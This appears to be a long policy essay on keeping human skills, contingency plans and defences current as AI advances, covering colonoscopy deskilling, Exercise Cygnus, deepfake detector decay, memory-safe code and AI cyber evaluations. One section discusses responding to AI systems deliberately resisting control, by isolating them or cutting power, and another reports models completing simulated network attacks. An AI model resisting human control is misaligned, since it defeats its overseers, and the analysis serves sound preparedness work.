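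In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, they compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after. For every 1,000 patients, that would mean 60 fewer with a detected adenoma.

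The comparison can't show that AI caused the decline, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients. A seasonal change, a longer-term trend or a different mix of patients could explain some or all of the decline. For instance, doctors may have used AI for the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas, leaving lower-risk patients for the unassisted examinations. The researchers could not adjust for every difference, but they still found a decline after adjusting for some.

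If AI did cause the decline, some continued practice without it was not enough to prevent that. The doctors each performed an average of 34 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after its introduction. They may have become used to waiting for the software to show them where to look. An earlier study found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when they used such software.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more, rather than counting adenomas.

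| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group from before the AI phase to after it. Three of the six experienced doctors found polyps less often after the AI phase, and the other three found them more often.

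The trial could have missed a moderate loss. The results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, but also with a small improvement. Several inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14. The inexperienced group also gained experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss caused by AI.

Both studies could be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers assessed their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. Their figures cover the whole last phase, which could also hide a brief decline at its start.

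They also discuss a 2026 study by Okumura and colleagues, which followed doctors for three years. The doctors did not get worse at finding adenomas without AI after the software arrived, and those who were already best at it kept improving. But over such a long period they could have improved for other reasons. So far the evidence gives some reason to worry about how people perform while they rely on AI, but little sign of permanent damage. It comes from one medical procedure, and other kinds of work may be different.

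### Falling back on people

A temporary loss of skill would still matter if an AI system failed without warning, or if its owner had to switch it off because it was behaving dangerously. A hospital could reschedule some colonoscopies until its doctors had readjusted. But a power company that used AI to detect intruders could be attacked before its staff had readjusted, so it would depend on how well they could do the work on the first day.

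Turnover makes the problem worse even if nobody forgets anything. If a company starts using AI for a task and 15% of its staff leave each year, people who joined after the change will make up more than half of the team after five years and 80% after ten. Many may never have done the work without AI, so they would have to learn for the first time a skill that retraining may restore in people who once had it. The Norwegian trial can't show how such recruits would perform, because even its inexperienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began.

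The company may also have too few people to do the work without AI. Suppose AI allows five analysts to review as many security alerts as 20 could by hand. Without it, those five could cover only a quarter of the alerts, even if they had kept all their skills. The company would need to decide beforehand which systems to protect first, or arrange to bring in extra staff.

One way to keep people ready is to have them do some of the work without AI. How much worse the work gets depends on how much the software normally helps. Going by the Norwegian results, if inexperienced doctors did one colonoscopy in ten without AI, they would miss a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in about eight more patients per 1,000. For experienced doctors the trial found no benefit from AI, so practising without it might make almost no difference to their results. The Polish results suggest that occasional unassisted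 work may not be enough, so an owner would also have to measure how well people perform without the software.

Public bodies that respond to AI incidents have a particular reason to practise this way. If their investigators use an AI model to read logs or trace an attack, they could lose that help if the incident involves the same model. At least some of the team would need to be able to investigate without it, and each of those people would need a trained replacement.

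## Contingency plans and exercises

Investigators who can work without AI still need a contingency plan that sets out whom to call, who may order a shutdown and what to do first. A written plan does not fade as a skill does, but it can become useless when circumstances change.

### How a plan goes out of date

Contact details are usually the first part of a plan to go out of date. Suppose a plan relies on ten named officials, and each has a 15% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that all ten are still in post is 67% after three months, 20% after a year and less than 1% after three years. Listing job titles instead of names helps until a reorganisation abolishes the jobs. Legal powers can also lapse, for example if a legislature granted them for a fixed period. If the threat changes, staff can follow the plan correctly and still fail because it was written for a different danger.

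A plan exists once somebody has written and approved it. It is current if someone has recently checked its contacts, legal powers and assumptions. It is exercised if the people who would carry it out have practised it under conditions realistic enough to expose mistakes. Exercises reveal faults in a plan as tests do in a standby generator, but weak ones leave some faults hidden.

### Plans that mainly reassure

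Some plans would not have worked even when they were new. The sociologist Lee Clarke, in *Mission Improbable* (1999), called these "fantasy documents", plans that have no real chance of success but persuade the public, and often the organisations that write them, that the danger is under control. Clarke recalls in a later essay, *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, that he got the idea while studying the 1989 Exxon oil spill in Alaska. In Valdez, the port where the Alaskan pipeline ends, he found a plan for nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

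The oil industry had spill plans with precise forecasts. Out of 4,000 barrels, 400 would evaporate or weather away, 1,000 would disperse, and skimmers would collect another 1,000. Workers would recover 1,500 of the remaining 1,600 barrels when they reached the shore, bringing the total recovered to 62.5%. Clarke counts recovering 20% as a success and says nobody had ever achieved it after a spill on open water. The industry also claimed it could deal with 8.4 million gallons, or 200,000 barrels. Its planners had taken assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where a clean-up can work, and applied them to large spills at sea.

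*Mauro F. Guillén's review* (2001) of the book describes the same habit at electricity companies. They often deal with storms but rarely with nuclear accidents, so they base their nuclear plans on their storm plans. Clarke and Perrow studied the abandoned Shoreham nuclear power station and concluded that such plans rest on little or no experience. They think this helps explain why organisations that run high-risk technology learn so little.

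Clarke is less clear about how much harm these plans do. Guillén points out that Clarke sometimes suggests they don't affect how an organisation behaves, and sometimes that they make its staff less vigilant. Guillén suspects that they do reduce vigilance but wants better evidence. If he is right, a fantasy document is worse than no plan. Clarke accepts that realistic planning has reduced the harm from several disasters, so he is not arguing against planning in general.

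Defenders of planning reply that planning is useful even when the plan fails. Writing and rehearsing a plan introduces people who would otherwise first meet in an emergency, and what they learn about each other can help in a disaster that nobody predicted. This benefit wears off quickly as people leave, because a working relationship needs both people. If 15% of staff leave each year, 61% will remain after three years, but only about 38% of the original pairs will be intact.

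### The UK's influenza strategy

The UK is a good test of both arguments because it had a pandemic strategy, rehearsed for a pandemic and then faced one. The Department of Health published the UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy in November 2011, after a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The document was still the only UK-wide pandemic strategy when Covid-19 arrived eight years later, and nobody had updated it. Officials put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% a year, which implies a 22% chance that the country would need the strategy within those eight years.

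*The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, found the strategy's aims reasonable. They were to limit the harm to health, society and the economy, and to keep the public's trust. Planners also meant the strategy to be adaptable to diseases other than flu. But they treated widespread infection as inevitable, so they planned for managing the sick and the dead rather than stopping the spread. They did not work out which restrictions would be proportionate to a milder or a deadlier disease.

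Officials recorded in November 2018 that the strategy needed a "refresh", and a year later they recorded this again with a six-month deadline. Without the refresh, the strategy included no lessons from outbreaks after it was written, such as those of Ebola and of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry doubts that the refresh would have helped, because officials had only minor changes in mind.

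Ministers abandoned the strategy in 2020. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, called it "woefully inadequate". Lockdown was improvised, and the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that there had been no guidelines on when to use it.

### What Exercise Cygnus found

The government had received a clear warning three years earlier from Exercise Cygnus, held from 18 to 20 October 2016. More than 950 people took part, most of them from their usual workplaces. The exercise simulated the seventh week of a flu pandemic that could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths.

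Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), dated July 2017 but published later, concluded that the UK's command structures were sound but that its plans, policies and capability could not cope with a severe pandemic. Some of the plans and organisations that the 2011 strategy referred to no longer existed or needed updating. Some organisations had no written plan and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 pandemic, and that memory was "currently being lost". Others had written their plans only in the few months before the exercise, so their staff had not trained with them.

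The exercise also showed that many legal restrictions would hinder a response unless the government lifted them. Participants' decisions about mass burials and which patients hospitals would treat relied on untested assumptions about how the public would react.

Cygnus gives some support to the defenders of planning. Eight of the 42 local resilience forums, which bring together local public services, took part. Six had exercised their flu plans since 2014, and most had revised and exercised them in the run-up to Cygnus. The prospect of a national exercise probably prompted some of this maintenance. Participants praised the joint working, and one said it had shown agencies outside the health service that a pandemic was their problem too. But most forums did not take part and so missed these benefits.

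Because the Cygnus scenario began in week seven, the exercise could not test whether the UK could stop or slow a pandemic at the start. A separate exercise earlier in 2016 covered MERS. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that nobody at the health department or Public Health England had considered the two exercises together and asked how to slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. None of the four nations had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown in an exercise.

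### What happened to the recommendations

In February 2017 a committee of ministers discussed the results. They agreed to consider whether people in non-essential jobs should stay at home, to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and to look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. All three would have been useful in 2020. The government set up the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in March 2017 to do the work, but the board left all three out of its work plan.

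The committee never met again, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. By then officials were busy with Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the board would have missed its deadline anyway. It had finished a draft bill of emergency powers and some work on managing excess deaths, but not its plans for extra hospital and social care capacity.

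In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete. The Department of Health and Social Care's *About Exercise Cygnus* says that the government accepted all 22 recommendations and that actions on all of them "have been taken forward". Both statements can be true, because an action can be taken forward without being finished, so the count of unfinished work is the better guide to readiness.

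Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that reports on the lessons of a disaster are often fantasy documents themselves. Officials produce them to prove they have done something, and it is hard to check afterwards whether anyone learned anything. The follow-up to Cygnus fits this description better than the 2011 strategy, which did not promise to stop a pandemic, or the Cygnus report, which was frank about the gaps. Much of the reassurance came from the board. Hancock told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry he had felt reassured because "there was a structure, a resourced structure to make it happen". Councils were less able to challenge this because the Local Government Association, which represents them, saw the Cygnus report only after another body went to court in 2020.

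Yellowhammer took staff away from pandemic work, but it also left the government with resources it could use against Covid-19, including about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy, larger stocks of critical medicines and a better understanding of supply chains. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister during the preparations, said they had made the UK "match fit" for the pandemic. He had an interest in saying so, but the extra staff and medicines did exist. Planning for one emergency can therefore help with another, although Yellowhammer could not make up for the lack of a plan for mass testing.

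### Exercise Pegasus and the new strategy

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the UK fully reassess its emergency strategy and hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. It accepted that exercises are expensive and distract ministers, but judged them worthwhile. It also agreed with Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, that important plans should carry an expiry date. An expiry date makes it easier to see when a plan has been neglected, though it doesn't ensure that anyone updates it.

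Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, tested much of what Cygnus had left out. Participants faced a new enterovirus from a fictional island instead of flu, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. The three days, between 18 September and 30 October, covered the disease's emergence, attempts to contain it and efforts to limit its effects. The government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament (2026).

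The government has promised the full Pegasus report for winter 2026, so it is too early to say how well the UK performed. The inquiry recommended a deadline of three months after an exercise ends. The report may not be very late if those months are counted from the recovery phase, but hospitals and councils will have waited more than a year for the detailed lessons of the first three phases.

Early findings did go into the UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), which replaced the 2011 strategy on 25 March, after more than 14 years. The improvements it sets out for England run to 2030. The health service is also helping to write a response plan organised by how a disease spreads, starting with airborne diseases, according to NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*. Such a plan should stay useful for longer than one written for flu, because a new virus will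 probably spread by a familiar route.

### Plans for serious AI incidents

Planning for AI incidents is much newer. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher notes that most of the closely related work is about a year old, including two proposals from RAND in 2025. He says Somani and colleagues emphasise organisations' readiness and coordination, while Boudreaux and colleagues concentrate on the institutions and governance a response needs first. A government would need both, because coordination achieves little if nobody has the authority to decide.

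In Gruetzemacher's own framework, who decides how to respond depends on the type of incident. For accidental losses of control, such as automated systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, he proposes circuit breakers that trip automatically, like the halts that stop trading in a falling stock market. People make the decision in advance, when they set the trigger. If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, officials would escalate step by step. They might first isolate the system, then shut down networks or data centres, and in the worst case cut power to whole regions. He thinks preparations for these steps need authorisation at the national security level.

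To turn this framework into a plan, a government would have to name the person who can order each step, a deputy, and the law that gives them the power. It would also need a way to detect an incident and confirm that it is real, which Gruetzemacher leaves out. He argues that the response should still work if detection and confirmation are poor. That seems doubtful for the harshest measures, because officials who can't tell whether an alarm is genuine may wait too long or cut the power unnecessarily.

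Clarke's criticism of the oil companies is relevant to these proposals, whose steps closely follow the standard procedure for computer security incidents. Companies have often isolated hacked servers, but that is little evidence of whether a country could shut down its data centres or power supply to contain an AI system. Officials can rehearse the decision, but they can't switch off a national grid for practice. They would also have to trust that the grid would restart, and many of the units meant to restart the Texas grid failed during the 2021 storm.

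Even basic procedures are still under discussion. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, made societal resilience one of four main areas of AI safety research. Its priorities include shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI and clear processes for passing on concerns within organisations.

### Telling the government in time

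A government can't start its own response to an incident until it learns of it. In August 2026 OpenAI learned of an incident involving access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September and later called its response "not good enough". The delay was at least ten days and could have been as long as 40. A national team that could start work within an hour would have made little difference during that time.

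The dates alone do not show whether OpenAI had no plan for telling governments, had an outdated one, or failed to follow a good one, and each problem would need a different remedy. A useful plan would specify which official to call in each country, how many hours the company has to call, and how sure it must be first. Calling on reasonable suspicion would produce some false alarms, but waiting for a full investigation could delay the call by weeks. A company can test its contact list cheaply by calling the numbers and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can act.

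### How often to revise an AI plan

A three-year review cycle is too slow for AI, though it may suit a pandemic strategy. To show why, the table uses the formula for hidden faults in standby equipment to calculate how much of the time a plan would be out of date. It assumes that changes in the outside world make the plan wrong at a steady average rate, and that each review finds and corrects the problem.

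| Time between reviews | One change every 10 years | One change every 2 years | Two changes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 14% | 48% | 83% |
| 1 year | 5% | 21% | 57% |
| 3 months | 1% | 6% | 21% |
| 1 month | 0.4% | 2% | 8% |

Nobody has measured these rates for AI plans, but two important changes a year is plausible when new models appear every few months. For instance, a plan that relies on a developer switching off its own model stops working once attackers can download a similar model and run it themselves. Bengio and colleagues estimate that openly available models lag the most capable ones by three to 12 months.

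Reviewing the plan whenever something important changes is more efficient than reviewing it constantly. If there are two such changes a year and each review takes two weeks, the plan is out of date about 8% of the time, the same as with monthly reviews but with a sixth of the work. Developers can do better because they know when they will release a model and can revise their plans beforehand. A government could do this only if developers shared their release dates. It would also need occasional scheduled reviews to catch changes that nobody noticed.

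Constant rewriting would leave staff with a new plan they have never practised, which is the problem that Cygnus exposed. The parts that people need to know by heart, such as who decides and whom to tell, should therefore change as little as possible. Details that depend on particular models can go in an annex. A reasonable schedule would be to test contacts monthly, revise the annex with each major model release, and review the decision rules and legal powers yearly alongside a full exercise. These intervals are a judgement, and a country with few staff might have to accept longer ones.

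Lessons from exercises would also have to reach people faster. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended publishing an action plan within six months of an exercise, but the Exercise Cygnus report alone took almost nine months. After that long, a report on an AI exercise could describe models that developers had already replaced.

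## Defences that AI progress makes obsolete

Officials can revise an outdated plan within weeks, but replacing a detection system or millions of lines of old software takes much longer. The owner may also not notice that the asset needs replacing, because it still runs as it did when it was new.

### Measuring obsolescence

To measure obsolescence, researchers leave a defence unchanged and test it against newer and newer threats. Software doesn't wear out, so any decline must come from changes in the cases it is tested on. The test also needs harmless cases from each period to measure false alarms, because a detector that labels everything fake will catch every fake.

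*DRIFT* (2026) reports a test of three detectors for web addresses generated by malicious programs. The researchers trained each detector on one year's addresses and tested it on addresses from later years, up to 2025. Detectors trained on 2023 data started with fairly low error rates but got much worse within one or two years.

Results like these can be converted into a depreciation rate. If a defence stops a share *p*₀ of attacks at first and *p*₁ after *t* years, it loses 1 − (*p*₁/*p*₀)^(1/*t*) of its protection each year. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) provide the figures for AI-generated images in *The Synthetic Media Shift*. They combined 10,866 such images posted on the social network X between 2023 and 2025 with an equal number of real photographs from the same years. They then ran three specialised detectors and three general-purpose AI models on the whole set without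 retraining any of them. The table shows four of the six.

| System | Fakes caught, early 2023 | Fakes caught, late 2025 | Loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE (specialised) | 75% | 39% | 23% |
| BFree (specialised) | 71% | 42% | 19% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general) | 61% | 46% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B (general) | 82% | 62% | 11% |

False alarms hardly changed, so the decline came from more missed fakes. All four rates exceed the 7.3% a year at which the water company's durable monitoring equipment lost its cost advantage.

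The rates also understate the loss because they measure accuracy from zero, while a detector is already useless if it does no better than chance, which is about 50%. RINE's accuracy fell from 74% to 54%, so its advantage over chance shrank from 24 percentage points to 4, a loss of about 51% a year. Gemma's advantage shrank by 18% a year.

These figures measure how much harder the images became to detect, which isn't quite the same as how a detector performs after someone buys it. BFree came out only in 2025, so no buyer ever got the 71% score from it. The general-purpose models may also have been trained on some of the older images, which would have raised their early scores.

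### Detectors of AI-generated media

The falls are larger on fakes that circulate in public than on academic test sets. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people flagged in 2024 as possibly AI-made. Some came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service popular with journalists, and others were posts that volunteers on X had marked as suspicious. The material came from 88 websites and covered 52 languages.

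Seven people labelled the items by tracing originals, consulting professional fact-checkers and looking for signs of manipulation. They left out any items they couldn't decide. The team's leader rechecked a tenth of the labels and disagreed with 7% to 9% of them, mostly about whether an item was decidable at all.

The researchers scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real item. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The first three columns of the table show the average score of three freely available detectors for each medium.

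| Medium | Original tests | Fakes from 2024 | After retraining on some of them | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report that detectors' scores fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the scores they list for video imply a fall of about 41%. Since a score of 0.5 is no better than chance, the detectors had lost around nine tenths or more of their useful ability. No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy, which the researchers estimate is the minimum for trained human analysts. The commercial products' audio scores may be too high, because the labellers sometimes used such products to help decide whether a voice was fake.

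Obsolescence explains only part of the fall. People often submitted items they couldn't judge themselves, so the items in the set are probably harder to judge than the average fake online. Some detectors may never have worked on such material, in which case the older tests missed a fault that was already there. Background music, for example, is not a new difficulty, yet it cut the accuracy of audio detectors by 18% even after retraining. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites another benchmark in which lowering file quality defeated most freely available detectors.

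The video results are better evidence of obsolescence. Two detectors were on average 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, the newer technology behind generators such as OpenAI's Sora. Retraining on recent examples cut that gap to about 5%.

The decline can also be fast. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, built a detector that caught 98.7% of fakes made with the same tools as its training examples, but 64.2% of fakes made with tools about six months newer. If that pace continued, the detector would lose 58% of its detection rate each year.

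The decline in detection might not continue, because the newer set included a kind of fake that was new to the detector, a whole video made from one still picture. One change of that kind is weak evidence about the effect of the next. The detector's AUC was also still 0.90 on the newer fakes, so its owner could have caught more of them just by lowering the threshold for flagging a fake, though this would have caused more false alarms.

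*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) gives another reason to doubt a steady decline. Across 21 generators released between 2016 and 2024, release date made no significant difference to the reliability of a detector's confidence scores, after adjusting for how well the detector performed on each generator. The researchers had expected the scores to be less reliable for newer generators. On face swaps, where the detector performed well, the scores stayed reliable from 2016 to 2023. With only 21 generators, the study could have missed a modest effect, but it suggests that owners would do better to test a detector on each important new generator than to replace it on a fixed schedule.

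The most recent results are worse. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a set of 271 real and 2,420 AI-generated clips of people speaking to a camera or an interviewer. The fakes came from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Nine recent detectors scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on these clips, down from between 0.76 and 0.94 on a 2025 test made up largely of face swaps and animated faces. All nine were trained on a collection of fakes published in 2019, so the low scores reflect old training data more than the limits of detection itself. The researchers did not test commercial products.

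People did poorly too. In 232 sessions with student volunteers, participants recognised 76.0% of real clips and 52.6% of fake ones. They called 24% of real clips fake, so if they had been guessing, they would have called about 24% of the fakes fake as well. Their 52.6% is well above that, though Shykula and colleagues call it barely above chance. For one generator, however, participants caught only 25% of the fakes, about what guessing would produce. Three of the detectors did comparatively well on those same clips, scoring 0.80 to 0.84, so software can evidently still find traces that people no longer see.

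### What retraining restores

Detectors need retraining as upkeep, but it works unevenly. Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on clips from a single new generator, and its scores on three commercial generators it had not seen rose from between 0.67 and 0.88 to at least 0.93. Retraining on clips from a second generator instead hardly changed the average score, and using a third lowered it. An owner can't easily tell in advance which examples will help.

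Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, are more pessimistic about preparing for generators that don't exist yet. They simulated seven years of new fakes in more than 600 runs, testing eight ways of updating four small detectors. None of the detectors did much better than chance on generators from later in the sequence. The researchers propose that each generator leaves its own mark, which doesn't carry over to others. In *DF26*, however, training on one generator helped with three others, which counts against the strong form of that idea. Both sets of results are compatible with the weaker claim that some generators resemble each other, but nobody knows beforehand which ones.

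Fontana and colleagues found that updating a detector by training it only on the newest fakes, with safeguards against forgetting the old ones, was about 155 times faster than full retraining. For the strongest of their four detectors, the best such method scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 for full retraining.

Retraining a deepfake detector on every known generator takes more work as generators accumulate. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) describes a standard procedure in which each round adds four new generators and retrains the detector on all generators so far. The tenth round covers 40 generators, and the ten rounds together cover 220, counting repeats, compared with 40 if each round covered only the new ones.

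Updating a detector requires collecting new fakes as well as computing power. Richings and colleagues found that the best results needed videos of at least 100 different people. With only a few dozen people, adapting the old detector worked better than training a new one.

Collecting examples from a new generator takes time, during which more generators appear. The seven generators in *DF26* came out at about three every four months. If collecting examples, retraining the detector and distributing the update took three months, the detector in use would usually be about two generators behind.

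### Why old code becomes safer

Software can become more secure as it ages. Google (2024) found this in Android when it studied memory-safety flaws, mistakes in how a program uses memory. These flaws are common in code in older languages such as C and C++, and attackers value them because they tend to be severe.

Most of these flaws are in new or recently changed code. People gradually find and fix them, so the number left in any piece of code shrinks roughly exponentially. If a flaw survives for 2.5 years on average, close to the figure for Android, new code has e^(5/2.5), or 7.4, times as many flaws as five-year-old code. With the longer lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured in open-source software in 2022, the ratio is 3.4.

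This is why patching alone never removes all the flaws. Suppose a program's developers add 100 flaws a year and each lasts 2.5 years on average, so the program has about 250 at any time. If the company finds and fixes flaws twice as fast, the total falls to 125, but it stays there only while the company keeps up that pace. If the developers instead stop adding flaws, the original 250 fall to 34 after five years and 5 after ten, with no increase in patching.

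Memory-safe languages nearly stop the inflow of new memory-safety flaws because they prevent most of them automatically. Android's developers began to favour these languages for new code around 2019 and left most of the old code in place. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities that year to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share was below 20% by late 2025. Google reports that the number of memory-safety flaws also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so the share did not shrink only because other flaws multiplied.

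Vander Stoep estimates that Android's code in Rust, a memory-safe language, has 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for its C and C++ code. The Rust figure rests on one flaw in five million lines, which the team caught before release. One flaw is thin evidence, but even if the expected number was five or six and only one turned up by chance, the density would still be roughly 900 times lower. Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws, but about 5,000 would have to remain undiscovered for it to match the C and C++ density.

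Rust also seems to reduce other upkeep. Android's developers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and spent 25% less time reviewing Rust code. Google is reporting on its own programme, and its engineers may have chosen Rust for work that suited it, but these figures at least give no sign that safer code takes more effort to maintain.

Google recommends writing new code in safe languages and making it work smoothly with old code, rather than rewriting everything. Google says, as Cybersecurity Dive also reported, that rewriting code brings less benefit as it ages because most of the flaws that people can find are already gone.

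### When AI gets better at finding flaws

That advice depends on how good people are at finding flaws. Researchers can measure how long a flaw lasted only after somebody finds it, so the decay curve leaves out undiscovered flaws. Suppose an old program began with 20 flaws that experts could find and 60 that were too obscure for them. After ten years, less than one of the 20 would be left, and the program would look almost clean. If a new AI model could then find half of the obscure flaws, the program would have 30 usable flaws the day the model came out, with no change to the code.

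Such jumps are plausible on current trends. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It measures how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this task length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above both trends.

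Many defences rely on attacks being laborious. If an attack takes *M* times as much work as AI models can do, and that capacity doubles every *T* months, the margin disappears after *T* × log₂*M* months. A tenfold margin would last 27 months at the slower doubling rate and 16 months at the faster one.

AISI is careful about these estimates because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and it has few timings of real people on those. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the tests could no longer measure its limits. In a separate exercise, a later version of Mythos Preview completed two simulated attacks on small company networks, the first in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. No model had completed the second before. Neither network had anyone defending it, so the results don't show how the model would do against a company with a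 working security team.

If models like these keep improving, rewriting old code in a memory-safe language may be worth more than Google's 2024 analysis implied, because that analysis assumed old code had few flaws left to exploit. The rewritten code would stay protected against memory-safety flaws however good attackers became at finding them, except in the small part (about 4% in Android's Rust) where developers switch off some of the language's checks.

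### Who gains from the new tools

Defenders can use the same models. AISI says defenders have already reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities. People disagree about whether defenders or attackers will gain more.

The hopeful argument is that a program has a finite number of flaws and each fix is permanent. A developer can search its own code before release, with full access and no need to avoid detection. In the invented example of a program that gains 100 flaws a year, cutting the average lifetime of a flaw from 2.5 years to three months would reduce the number present at any time from 250 to 25. AI developers can also give defenders access to a powerful model before anyone else.

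Some people expect AI to help attackers more than defenders, because an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find nearly all of them, write fixes that don't break anything and persuade owners to install them. AI may also help programmers write much more code, and if that code added ten times as many new flaws, it would cancel the gain from finding each one ten times faster. Google noted in 2024 that attackers were exploiting known flaws faster and faster.

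Much depends on how long defenders have the better tools to themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that openly available models lag the best by three to 12 months, which gives a rough range. Android's patch window alone is 90 days, which Vander Stoep describes as the industry standard. Suppose developers take those three months to fix the flaws a new model finds, and half of the remaining devices install the fix each month after that. If attackers get a similar model after three months, every device is still exposed. If they get it after six months, an eighth are exposed, and after a year, about 0.2%.

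That arithmetic leaves out devices that never receive updates. If they are a tenth of the total, a tenth stays exposed no matter how long the head start. A phone maker's products may therefore become more secure while a water utility with 20-year-old control equipment becomes less secure, even though both companies have access to the same AI. The two sides of the dispute may also be describing different periods. Attackers could do well for the first year or two, while old flaws remain open, and defenders could do better later if new code contains fewer flaws.

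### Test results that expire

Governments and companies rely on safety assessments to decide how an AI model may be used and what other protection they need, but an assessment covers only the version the testers had. AISI's first published results for Mythos Preview came from an earlier version than the one that completed both simulated attacks. AISI also warns that large gains can arrive without a new model release.

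The answer can also change while the model stays the same. AISI limits each attempt at its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This keeps its results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. In the simulated attacks it allowed up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably have kept improving beyond that. A finding that a model cannot do something dangerous may stop being true when a user spends more money or connects the model to better tools. It is less durable than a finding that the model can, because extra effort won't make the model less capable.

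Tests also wear out. In July 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 very hard mathematics problems, and the best score was about 5%. About 14 months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it could no longer be used to distinguish between stronger models. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the problems changed. FrontierMath doesn't measure safety, but AISI's tests also became saturated.

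Using the formula for goods that expire all at once and a 3% discount rate, a government that must replace a test suite every 14 months for ever pays about 29 times the price of the first one in present value. For a medicine that lasts five years, the multiple is about 7.2.

Even that assumes each replacement test costs the same, but harder tests usually cost more. A laboratory needs 720 hours of skilled work to time three experts on each of 20 tasks that take 12 hours. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, then a year later, tasks equally hard for the models would take experts about 70 hours each, and the timings would need 4,200 hours. Running the models also becomes more expensive, since an attempt with 100 million tokens uses 40 times as many as one with 2.5 million.

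Each new model version adds to the cost of testing. In an invented example, a test suite costs $2 million and lasts 14 months, which works out at about $1.7 million a year. If each full assessment costs $200,000 and a developer changes its model every two months, assessments add another $1.2 million a year for that one model. A laboratory could save money by running a few sensitive tasks on every version and repeating the full assessment only when those results shift. It would still need a full assessment from time to time to catch changes that those tasks miss.

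### Defences that hold their value

Defences that rely on physical constraints mostly don't become obsolete as AI improves. Nobody can use a network to alter a backup disk that is unplugged and locked in a cupboard, however capable AI becomes. An employee could still be tricked into connecting the disk, and it can fail with age, so its owner has to restrict access and test it.

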